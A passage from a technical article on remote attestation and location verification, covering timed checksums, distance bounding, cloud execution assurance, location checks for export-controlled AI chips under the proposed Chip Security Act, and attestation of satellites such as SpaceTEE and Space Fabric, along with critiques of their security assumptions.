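Kovah and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2012 with a system similar to Pioneer for office computers. It detected tampering across 10 network links even though the attacker's version was only 1.7% slower on average. They also tested a version in which the computer's TPM does the timing. The TPM signs its clock value together with the verifier's nonce, and the computer calculates the checksum using that signature as the challenge. The TPM then signs the checksum together with its new clock value. The verifier subtracts one clock value from the other, so network delay doesn't affect the measurement. However,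 this version needs protected hardware, which the method was meant to do without.

RealSWATT, published in 2021 by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, is for devices that can't interrupt their work to be checked. It reserves one core of a cheap two-core processor for attestation and leaves the other for the device's normal work. The researchers ran it over Wi-Fi on a medical device, a smart plug, a smoke detector and a light bulb.

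### Why the method fails over long distances

These systems work best when the verifier is on the same local or company network. The verifier measures computing time and travel time together, and travel time varies from one message to the next. To detect tampering in a single run, the extra computing time must be greater than that variation:

```
slowdown × checksum time > variation in network delay
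```

| Variation in network delay | Shortest useful checksum if tampering adds 13% | Shortest useful checksum if tampering adds 1.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 8 milliseconds | 59 milliseconds |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 200 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds | 12 seconds |

Asking for a longer checksum gives a compromised machine more time to get help from another computer. Suppose the checksum takes 12 seconds on the machine and 6 seconds on a faster computer that the attacker owns. The machine can forward the challenge to that computer, which leaves 6 seconds for the messages to travel there and back. On a local network, the verifier's owner may be able to prevent this by cutting the machine off from other computers during the test, but can't do so from another continent.

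An operator with physical access can defeat a timed checksum without a second computer, by replacing the processor with a faster one. The hospital therefore could not use a timed checksum in place of a protected key.

### Distance bounding

Timing gives firmer evidence about location, because the limit comes from physics and not from a guess about the attacker's best code. Brands and Chaum published the first distance-bounding protocol in 1993. The verifier sends a question, times the answer and computes

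```
distance ≤ c × (round trip − processing time) / 2
```

where *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If 10 milliseconds remain after subtracting the processing time, the signal can have covered at most 3,000 kilometres, so the machine is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. A verifier that suspects the operator should still use 1,500, because the operator could have set up a radio link, which is almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

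The verifier should be equally cautious about processing time and subtract only the shortest time that any machine could need, or nothing at all. If it subtracts 4 milliseconds but the machine took only 1, the machine could be 450 kilometres beyond the calculated limit.

An ordinary quote is much too slow for this. The physical TPM that Schear and colleagues tested took 725 milliseconds to create one. If the verifier subtracted nothing for that, the limit would be about 109,000 kilometres, more than eight times the Earth's diameter. Brands and Chaum solved this problem by keeping the signature out of the timed part:

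1. The machine picks a series of random bits and sends a commitment to them, such as a hash of the bits together with a random number. The commitment fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts its clock.
3. The machine combines that bit with its own next bit, replying 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. A simple circuit can do this in nanoseconds.
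4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
5. The machine reveals its bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

A machine that is too far away could reply in time only by guessing the answer before the question arrived. Each guess would have a 50% chance of being right, so the chance of guessing all 32 replies correctly would be about one in 4 billion.

An operator can delay replies to make a machine seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Network congestion also only adds delay, so the verifier can repeat the whole test and keep the fastest run. One run in which all 32 replies are fast and correct is enough to show that the machine is close. Variation in network delay is therefore much less of a problem here than for a timed checksum.

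The limit applies to whatever holds the secrets, which may not be the machine the verifier cares about. If the operator copies the signing key to a small computer next to the verifier, that computer will pass while the real machine could be anywhere in the world. The operator can also cheat without copying the key if software on the machine can read the random bits in advance. The operator sends the bits to an accomplice near the verifier, who gives the timed replies, and the distant machine signs at the end, when nobody is timing it. Protected hardware must therefore generate the bits, keep them secret and give the replies itself.

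Distance bounding also can't stop a cuckoo attack if the attacker's second machine is nearby, since that machine really is within the limit.

### Having someone vouch for the location

A relying party often cares less about a machine's coordinates than about who guards the building. For example, a bank's customers may want to know that the bank's confidential VM runs in a large cloud company's data centre, where a thief would have trouble attaching an interposer. Ordinary attestation evidence would look the same if the bank ran the VM on a server in its own office.

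*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which requires two quotes. Intel's hardware provides the usual TDX quote, and a physical or virtual TPM on the same machine provides the other, signed with a key certified by the cloud provider. As the VM starts, it records corresponding measurements in TDX's runtime registers and in the virtual TPM's registers, and the verifier checks that they match.

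Two machines that start the same software produce the same measurements, so an operator could pair a TDX quote from a server in the office with a TPM quote from a genuine cloud machine, and their measurements would still match. In DCEA, software inside the VM therefore also ties the two quotes together cryptographically. If the customer rents a whole physical machine, another Intel feature measures the hypervisor, and the virtual TPM's attestation key is available only if the hypervisor is the expected one.

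The prototype runs on Intel TDX machines in Google Cloud. Rezabek and colleagues say that AMD's SEV-SNP would need runtime registers like those of TDX before it could support the method. They also say the method doesn't suit clouds that put their own firmware layer inside the customer's VM, because the virtual TPM and the processor then measure different components.

DCEA requires the relying party to trust both Intel and the cloud provider. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the provider's interest in its reputation and future revenue to keep it honest. This is reasonable for the bank's customers but does not help the hospital. The TPM also identifies the provider but not the building, so the provider still has to say which building the machine is in.

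Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement relies on trust in a different party, the machine's owner. The owner signs a statement that a particular platform belongs to them, and the verifier matches this statement to the platform in the evidence. This helps a relying party that trusts the owner and wants to exclude keys stolen from other people's machines. In *Space Fabric* (Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom, 2026), a group of ground stations vouches for which satellite ran a program.

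| Evidence | What it can show | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Distance bounding | The secrets are within a certain distance of a server | Whoever runs that server, and the maker of the hardware that holds the secrets |
| DCEA | The VM runs on a machine that a cloud provider has certified | Intel and the cloud provider |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | A named owner claims the machine | Intel and the owner |

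Only the first of these measures location. If someone quietly moved a certified server to another country, the other two would presumably still pass until the provider or owner withdrew its statement.

### Locating AI chips under export control

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the rules by buying chips through other countries. The owner may then be the smuggler, so the owner's endorsement is very weak evidence, as is a cloud provider's if the provider is under suspicion. Timing looks more useful because it doesn't depend on the owner's honesty.

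TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* describes a basic design in which the chip communicates with a server over a secure channel, and the server estimates the chip's location from how long its messages take. Tim Fist, a former engineer, told reporters that this would show which country a chip is in.

Whether response time can rule out a country depends on where the server is. Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets a reply from one of them in 8 milliseconds. Even if the server subtracts nothing for processing, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. Hanoi is a much harder case because it is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within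 a millisecond to rule out China by distance alone, and the chip's firmware might take longer than that to respond.

Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs has its own attestation key, so if the server has a list of the keys, one chip in Kuala Lumpur can't respond in place of a thousand others. A smuggler would have to extract each chip's key and leave the keys on a computer in Malaysia. TEE.fail did not extract any GPU keys, but the smuggler would own the chips and could take as long as necessary.

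Keeping the chips offline would be easier for the smuggler. The server would then receive no reply, which is a reason to send an inspector but doesn't prove smuggling, since a chip may be broken, in storage or on an isolated network. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A customer in China could rent time on a chip in Malaysia, and every reply would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia.

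### Nvidia's software and the prototypes

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a GPU was in. The software uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, along with the GPU's confidential computing features. Customers choose whether to install it.

The GPU's signature covers its identity, firmware and settings, but not its country, which someone estimates from the delay. This evidence is good enough for an honest owner who wants to find stolen chips. Catching a dishonest owner would require a compulsory check and a timed reply from the GPU's protected hardware.

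The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory chip security, says working prototypes already run on H100s. It also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". A prototype can show that a cooperative chip replies fast enough, but testing its security would require giving attackers control of the host computer and the network, as well as some chips to take apart.

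### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of this check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and lawmakers then moved to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

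The version that Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. Negotiators may have changed the wording since then. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the department names. The department could choose among these mechanisms and vary them by region and by company:

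| Mechanism | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Inspectors |
| Periodic "attestations" that all chips are accounted for | The word of a US-based company or another that the department considers reliable |
| Replies to a "trusted landmark server" | Timing, and secure software or firmware on the chip |
| Another mechanism or a combination | The department's judgement that it gives significant confidence |

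"Attestation" in the second row means a company's statement about its own stock, made without cryptography. A company could therefore comply with the Act without technical proof of any chip's location. An August 2025 draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, was stricter and required a mechanism that permits location verification.

The June text does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. Any timing scheme would then have to use the keys and circuits that chips already contain, which probably rules out the nanosecond replies of a purpose-built distance-bounding circuit. Every extra millisecond of uncertainty about the reply time adds 150 kilometres to the distance limit, which is tolerable for Kuala Lumpur but not for Hanoi.

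The requirements have also loosened in other ways. The May 2025 version set a 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes required exporters to report chips whose location a mechanism failed to confirm, but the June version says only that the final rule "may include" such a requirement. The June version also lets the department waive the rules if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and certain other conditions are met.

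Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can bring missing chips back for the day. The department could choose random dates when it writes the rules, but it would need people to make the visits. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten employees to write rules, process licences and prepare reports.

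### Objections from industry and from China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade groups want the technology validated at a global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the validation.

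Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and co-sponsors the Act, disputes that tracking is infeasible. He told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026, he said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

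Calling location checks "infeasible" seems too strong. Servers can already time replies, the chips have keys, and knowing that a chip is within a thousand kilometres of a server is enough in many places. A better objection is that the checks are untested, at least against owners who try to cheat. Even so, a check that forced smugglers to extract a key from every chip would make smuggling slower and more expensive.

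Beijing has denounced the Act and two related export measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, citing calls in the US for tracking functions. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches.

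The concern about kill switches has some basis, because Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The June text includes a disclaimer that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. That is weaker than a ban, and a buyer who can't inspect Nvidia's firmware can't confirm that a location check does nothing else.

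## Attesting computers in orbit

A smuggler who owns an AI chip can take it apart to look for its key, but nobody will be able to do that to the chips that companies plan to put into orbit. Nvidia announced one such system, Kyber Galaxy, on 1 December 2026. It is a version of the Vera Rubin platform that Nvidia redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026), and it will go into SpaceX's Starmind satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). It combines 72 GPUs with 36 ordinary processors, and the companies plan to launch it in 2027 (Udinmwen, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*, 2026).

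Google's Suncatcher prototype is much smaller. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Orbital Compute Has Two Business Models. Only One Has a P&L* (2026), it has four of Google's TPU chips and about 1 kilowatt of solar power, which lets it run one chip for roughly 20 minutes at a time. The article also mentions Satlyt, a start-up whose software already runs on three spacecraft it doesn't own. Satlyt is in much the same position as the hospital with its rented server, except that the machine's operator can't reach it either.

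### What changes when nobody can reach the machine

After launch, a technician can no longer tamper with the computer by opening it and attaching an interposer. Nor can anyone inspect it, replace a faulty part or plug in a cable to find out why it fails attestation. According to The CyberWire, designers can use this isolation to protect keys, but their security decisions become "particularly consequential" because nobody can change the hardware later.

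Being in orbit doesn't protect a computer from attacks that need only software. An operator who can update a satellite's firmware by radio could still try an attack like Fabricked, which targets AMD's confidential VMs and requires control of the hypervisor and firmware. An attacker may also already have hardware on board. In *SpaceComputer and Spacemanic Partner on Security Demo Mission*, Filip Rezabek, a co-founder of the Singapore company SpaceComputer, told Payload that 20 to 30 customers' payloads may share one satellite, and that an attacker could be in any of them.

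### SpaceTEE: orbit as a tamper barrier

The idea of putting a computer in orbit to keep attackers away from it goes back at least to Michalevsky and Winetraub's *SpaceTEE* (2017). They designed a certificate authority that would run in a CubeSat, a standard small satellite that can be a 10-centimetre cube. They argued that even a government could not capture such a satellite, only destroy it, which would stop the service without revealing any keys. Military radar tracks objects in orbit down to the size of a baseball, and much of this data is public, so users could watch for anything approaching the satellite and stop trusting it if something did.

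The satellite would generate its key pair after launch and broadcast the public key. Ground stations in different places would compare the keys they received, and the satellite would go into service once enough of them matched. An attacker trying to substitute another key would have to imitate the satellite's signal at many stations over a long period, which would probably take a second satellite in a similar orbit.

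An attacker who took over a ground station could still send the satellite a forged certificate to sign. The satellite would therefore keep a running hash of everything it had signed and broadcast that too. Anyone could check the hash against a public log of certificates, and the two would not match if the satellite had signed a forged certificate that was missing from the log.

Tampering before launch is harder to detect from the ground. Michalevsky and Winetraub suggest measuring the satellite's moment of inertia, which depends on how its mass is distributed, and comparing it with how the satellite spins in orbit. Added hardware would change the result, though perhaps only slightly. For example, a 1-gram circuit placed 4 centimetres from the axis raises the moment of inertia of a uniform 1.33-kilogram cube, the maximum mass they give for a CubeSat of this size, by about 0.07%. Replacing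 a chip with a malicious one of the same weight would hardly change it. Michalevsky and Winetraub acknowledge that the method needs further analysis.

The SpaceTEE paper estimates that building and launching one satellite would cost $170,000. The satellite's radio could receive one certificate request every 20 seconds, or about 30 during the ten minutes of contact in each orbit. That might be enough for a certificate authority, but it is far too slow for patient records. The paper describes a design and reports no flight.

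### Space Fabric: keys that do not exist before launch

SpaceTEE's ground stations agree on a key, but they get no signed evidence of which software uses it. Space Fabric adds that evidence. Rezabek and colleagues published Space Fabric in March 2026, and SpaceComputer is developing it as a product.

Its central part is a small computer with a TEE based on Arm's TrustZone. Two secure elements, small chips that store keys and sign with them, sit beside the processor. One, NXP's SE050, has a secret design but has passed a demanding security certification. The other, Tropic Square's TROPIC01, has a published design, so outsiders can examine its circuits and firmware.

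When the computer first starts in orbit, each secure element generates two key pairs, one to identify the satellite and one to sign evidence. Someone who broke into a chip factory would therefore find no copies of the private keys, which can't leave the chips. Before launch, the verifier receives only public information, such as the chips' serial numbers, their certificates, and a hash of each chip's locked settings.

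Someone with access before launch could switch the computer on early to make it generate its keys on the ground. The attestation software guards against this by checking that the key slots are empty before generating keys, and the verifier can check that software's hash.

Both chips sign the evidence, so Rezabek and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to compromise both manufacturers to forge it. This seems right for an attacker who wants to steal the keys, but it would be easier to take control of the attestation software, which runs on one processor and sends the measurements to both chips. The attacker could then send both chips the same false measurements and get two genuine signatures, just as a TPM will sign a false hash.

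The design also allows a verifier to accept one chip's signature if the other chip fails. That could keep a damaged satellite in service, but an attacker who had compromised one manufacturer would then only have to disable the other manufacturer's chip.

### Hello, hello-ack and key-verify

The same hardware and software on Earth could produce very similar evidence. To show that the computer is in orbit, ground stations vouch for its keys after communicating with it directly. Rezabek and colleagues call this the Satellite Execution Assurance Protocol. It works as follows:

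1. As the satellite passes over, a ground station sends a "hello" message with a nonce and its signature.
2. The satellite's TEE checks the signature against its list of stations. It answers with a "hello-ack" message containing its public keys, its signatures on the nonce, and evidence signed by both secure elements.
3. The station checks the signatures and how long the exchange took, and has a verifier appraise the evidence. If everything passes, the station signs the satellite's public keys together with the time. It sends this endorsement back in a "key-verify" message.
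4. The satellite repeats the exchange with other stations. When it has enough endorsements with timestamps close enough together, the TEE bundles them into a certificate and signs it.

Each exchange transfers about 1.9 kilobytes and should take less than a second. The satellite goes through this process only once. After that, it can answer a challenge with new evidence and the existing certificate, so a relying party doesn't need to contact the stations. The list of stations is part of the measured software, so the verifier can check whose endorsements the satellite accepts.

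### Why the satellite needs eight endorsements

Some stations may be dishonest, and an attacker may control the radio link to an honest one. The attacker could then connect that station to a computer on Earth, and the station would endorse the wrong computer. The number of endorsements therefore has to exceed the number an attacker could collect this way:

```
endorsements needed = t_GS + 2 × t_ch + 1
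```

Here t_GS is the number of corrupt stations, and t_ch is the number of links to honest stations that an attacker can control at once. With 3 corrupt stations and 2 corrupt links, the satellite needs 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 endorsements. An attacker could collect at most 7, so at least one of the 8 must come from an honest station over an uncorrupted link.

The formula counts each link twice because the attacker can switch links partway through the time window in which the satellite accepts endorsements. In an example from Rezabek and colleagues, the attacker can control one link at a time and must hold it for at least 6 seconds before switching. The satellite accepts endorsements dated less than 6 seconds apart. The attacker controls the first station's link from second 0 to second 6 and gets an endorsement at second 3, then switches to another station's link and gets a second endorsement at second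 7. Both count because they are 4 seconds apart. To get a third, the attacker would have to hold the second link for 6 seconds and switch again, and by then the first endorsement would be too old.

Requiring the timestamps to be closer together wouldn't help. The attacker could delay the first exchange until just before the switch and complete the second just after it.

### Do hours of collecting fit the time window?

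A satellite in low orbit needs far longer than 6 seconds to collect eight endorsements. Rezabek and colleagues estimate that it takes about 6 to 11 hours with a sparse network of 8 to 12 stations, and they set the window at 12 hours.

Eight endorsements barely fit within the time limit. If the satellite meets one new station in each 95-minute orbit, the first and last endorsements are 11 hours and 5 minutes apart. One missed contact would increase the gap to 12 hours and 40 minutes, and the first endorsement would no longer count. The network may also be too small, because eight endorsements require at least 13 stations if the three corrupt stations refuse to endorse the satellite and the attacker blocks two links.

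A more serious problem with the security argument is that the design assumes an attacker who controls one station's link can't switch to another for the length of the window, which is 12 hours. Rezabek and colleagues justify this by saying that the satellite is over each station for only 5 to 10 minutes, and nobody can move radio equipment to the next station that fast.

That explains why an attacker couldn't follow the satellite from station to station, but not why the attacker would need 12 hours to switch. The attacker could place equipment near several stations in advance, or break into the stations' radio systems over the internet without having to move anything.

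If the attacker can switch links once per orbit, 2 links at a time yield 6 endorsements in three orbits. The 3 corrupt stations bring the total to 9, one more than a certificate needs. By the same reasoning, a certificate would need 22 endorsements to keep the 12-hour window safe against this attacker, and the sparse network has fewer than 22 stations.

A geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on Earth, would avoid most of this difficulty. Because it can always reach the same stations, it could collect all its endorsements within minutes. The design would then only need to assume that an attacker can't switch links in that time. A denser network of stations would also shorten the collection time for satellites in low orbit, though not as much.

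### A relay that looks identical from the ground

Rezabek and colleagues list four limits that their protocol cannot overcome:

| What the attacker controls | What the protocol can't guarantee | How the design responds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the satellite outside the TEE | That the TEE can communicate with the ground at all | A protected counter lets a verifier notice gaps afterwards |
| The satellite's communications, and a TEE on Earth | That the answer came from the satellite's own TEE | The operator registers the chips before launch |
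| The links to every station | That the satellite gets a certificate, or that a computer on Earth doesn't | The design assumes a limit on the number of corrupt links |
| All the data that reaches the TEE | That the satellite knows where a station is | The satellite relies on the stations' keys and the number of endorsements |

The second limit is the most damaging for a system meant to show where a computer is. An honest station sends its nonce to the satellite over an uncompromised link. The satellite's ordinary software, which the attacker controls, forwards the nonce to a TEE on Earth instead of the one on board. The TEE on Earth computes the answer, and the satellite passes it to the station. Because the signal comes from the satellite, the station can't distinguish this answer from one that the satellite's TEE computed. More endorsements don't help, because the attacker can relay every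 station's nonce in the same way.

The protocol's security argument rules this out on the assumption that a message cannot travel to Earth, get an answer and return to the satellite within the communication window. That is hard to accept for a satellite at 500 kilometres, because a pass lasts several minutes and the extra trip takes between 3 and 17 milliseconds. The exact time depends on the location of the receiving antenna, which could be anywhere within about 2,400 kilometres of the point below the satellite. Distance bounding might detect the delay, but only with a purpose-built reply circuit on the satellite, since the secure elements take 100 milliseconds or more to sign.

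### Does registering the chips before launch solve this?

Rezabek and colleagues answer that the verifier knows which chips are on the satellite because the operator registers their identifiers before launch. A TEE on Earth with other chips would therefore fail the check.

This works against outsiders, because someone who takes over the satellite's radio doesn't have the registered chips, which are in orbit. But a dishonest operator could register one set of chips, keep them in an office and launch a satellite with a different set. The satellite would relay each nonce to the office, where the registered chips would sign it. The stations would detect a satellite in the right orbit, and the verifier would receive the right identifiers. The operator could then open the computer in the office and attack it at leisure.

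The paper acknowledges that it relies on the operator to register the devices correctly, and calls this a standard requirement. But it also aims to protect customers "even if the satellite operator behaves adversarially". It can do so only if someone other than the operator registers the chips and makes sure they are on the satellite when it launches. An independent inspector could seal the computer, watch the satellite's builders install it and stay with it until launch.

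The claim that no critical key exists on Earth also has a gap. A serial number can't prove that a new public key comes from a particular chip, because serial numbers are not secret and any computer can repeat one. The chip has to sign a statement with a key that the verifier can already check. The paper relies on a signed report from the SE050 and a device certificate from the TROPIC01, which suggests that each chip already has a key before launch that its manufacturer vouches for. Anyone who copied those earlier keys might be able to vouch for false ones. Generating the working keys in orbit still helps, because a thief would have to impersonate the chip when the verifier first accepts its keys and could not do so later.

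According to SpaceComputer's paper, the system's security depends on trusting the payload's owner to supply genuine hardware and keep it intact until launch, and on the assumption that the TEE resists attack. This contradicts chief executive Daniel Bar's statement to Payload that "there is no part in the process that needs to be trusted".

### A prototype on the ground and a delayed flight

Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype from a USB Armory, a computer about the size of a memory stick, and a Raspberry Pi that acted as the satellite's untrusted main computer. They checked the prototype's evidence with Veraison. Their collection times are estimates for a satellite at 500 kilometres, so nobody has yet shown how the protocol handles real missed contacts.

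Werner reported in *SpaceComputer to conduct on-orbit test of secure computing infrastructure* (April 2026) that SpaceComputer was preparing to test its hardware in orbit later that year. New Space Economy gave the date as October and said the flight would test key generation in orbit and signing by both secure elements. There seems to be no public report that the flight took place. Payload corrected its story to say that a demonstration flight on a satellite from Spacemanic would launch in 2027.

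Even after a successful flight, attesting a machine like Kyber Galaxy would take much more work. Space Fabric's small computer can provide evidence about itself, but not about 72 GPUs next to it. The GPUs would need their own evidence, tied to the certificate from the ground stations. According to the paper, other TEEs, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, could use the protocol if they can sign a measurement together with a nonce.

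The stations would also have to be independent of the operator. If SpaceX ran every station that could communicate with its Starmind satellites, a customer who distrusted SpaceX would gain nothing from eight endorsements.

### Tampering before launch

Orbit protects a computer in whatever state it was in at launch. An interposer fitted in the factory would go up with the satellite, and nobody could remove it. It could record traffic on the memory bus for years and send the data through the satellite's radio.

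Many companies handle a satellite's hardware, including the chip makers, the board and satellite assemblers, and the launch company. The threat model of Rezabek and colleagues excludes malicious hardware added before launch. Using two secure elements from different makers reduces the reliance on either maker, but there is still only one processor, which comes from one company.

Designers are also tempted to leave out protection on computers bound for orbit. The wires between the prototype's processor and its SE050 are unencrypted, which the paper considers defensible on a sealed satellite. It suggests that memory encryption could also be omitted to save power. Rezabek and colleagues caution that the hardware needs full protection until launch, and that isolation should supplement security features, not replace them. But the circuits for memory encryption can't be removed after launch, so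 a designer who omits them to save power also leaves the memory unencrypted on the ground. An implant added at the factory can then read it directly.

The best remedy is probably for the customer to order several identical computers, choose one at random for launch and have a laboratory take the others apart. This would help detect tampering that affected the whole batch. To guard against tampering with the chosen unit, the customer would have to rely on seals, cameras and inspectors until launch.

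### Radiation that looks like an attack

In orbit, a charged particle can flip a bit in memory or cause a short circuit that destroys a chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Radiation also slowly degrades transistors, and Rezabek and colleagues consider this the main limit on the life of ordinary commercial chips in low orbit.

A wrong hash or an invalid signature can be caused by an attacker or by a flipped bit in a program, a nonce or a key. A technician could examine a machine on Earth to find out which it was, but the verifier of a satellite has to decide from messages alone.

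Repeating a failed check is a reasonable first step, since a bit flipped in one message won't carry over to the next. A restart clears flipped bits from working memory, though it also clears malware that exists only there. If the error remains, the fault may be in permanent storage, and the machine can load a second copy of its software. But if the verifier attributes one failed check a day to radiation and ignores it, malware can fail that often without consequences.

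Radiation is very unlikely to turn a wrong hash into the expected one. A flipped bit in the code that enforces a rule is a greater danger, since it could have the same effect as a deliberate attack with a laser or voltage spike. In some schemes, a faulty signature can also reveal the private key, so Michalevsky and Winetraub have the satellite check each signature after computing it.

The processor's error-correcting memory fixed every flipped bit in radiation tests, but it held only 2 megabytes. A machine with 72 GPUs would have vastly more memory for particles to hit. Space Fabric's plans include a complete second computer and shielding over the most important chips, but the published prototype has only one computer with a TEE.

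### Years of service without a repair

Rezabek and colleagues estimate that CubeSats last 2 to 5 years in low orbit, while large communications satellites often have to work for about 15. Over that time, algorithms weaken, companies close and researchers find flaws in hardware that nobody can replace.

Space Fabric's secure elements sign with elliptic curves, and no update can make them produce post-quantum signatures. The TEE's software could add a post-quantum signature, but that signature's key would be in the processor's memory instead of a protected chip. Once quantum computers could forge the chips' signatures, the evidence would depend entirely on that less protected key.

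The group of ground stations will change too. Under Space Fabric's rules, at least t_GS + 1 members (4 in the example above) must sign the new members' keys before the satellite accepts them. Honest stations then delete their old keys, so that someone who breaks in years later can't impersonate the old group.

Withdrawing a key is harder. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) proposes placing certificate authorities in orbit, and warns that the usual online checks of whether a certificate is still valid face significant challenges in space. A satellite that has missed the latest update may continue to accept a station whose key has been stolen.

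The satellite's own radio is another long-term weakness. Space Fabric's threshold assumes that an attacker has to take over the link to each station separately, but one flaw in the radio could give an attacker all the links. *SatBleed* (2026) examines the security of the standard communication modules that satellite builders buy. A flaw in a popular module could affect many satellites and would let an outsider attempt the relay that otherwise requires the operator's help. Builders can fix the module's software by radio if the faulty radio still accepts the update.

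Satellites that use Intel's or AMD's TEEs also depend on the manufacturer for their entire service life, because a firmware update may require a new certificate from that company. A satellite launched in 2027 with a 15-year life would operate until 2042, long after Intel plans to end support for SGX.

Space Fabric avoids this dependence because its operator runs the verifier and registers the chips, but the customer then depends on the operator's records for just as long. If the operator goes bankrupt, the satellite may continue to sign valid evidence after the reference values needed to check it are lost.

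A satellite in low orbit usually burns up in the atmosphere at the end of its life, along with any keys left in its chips. Rezabek and colleagues count this as an advantage over servers on Earth, which someone might recover and examine after their owner discards them. Operators of geostationary satellites normally move them to a slightly higher orbit instead and leave them there, with any unerased keys still inside.
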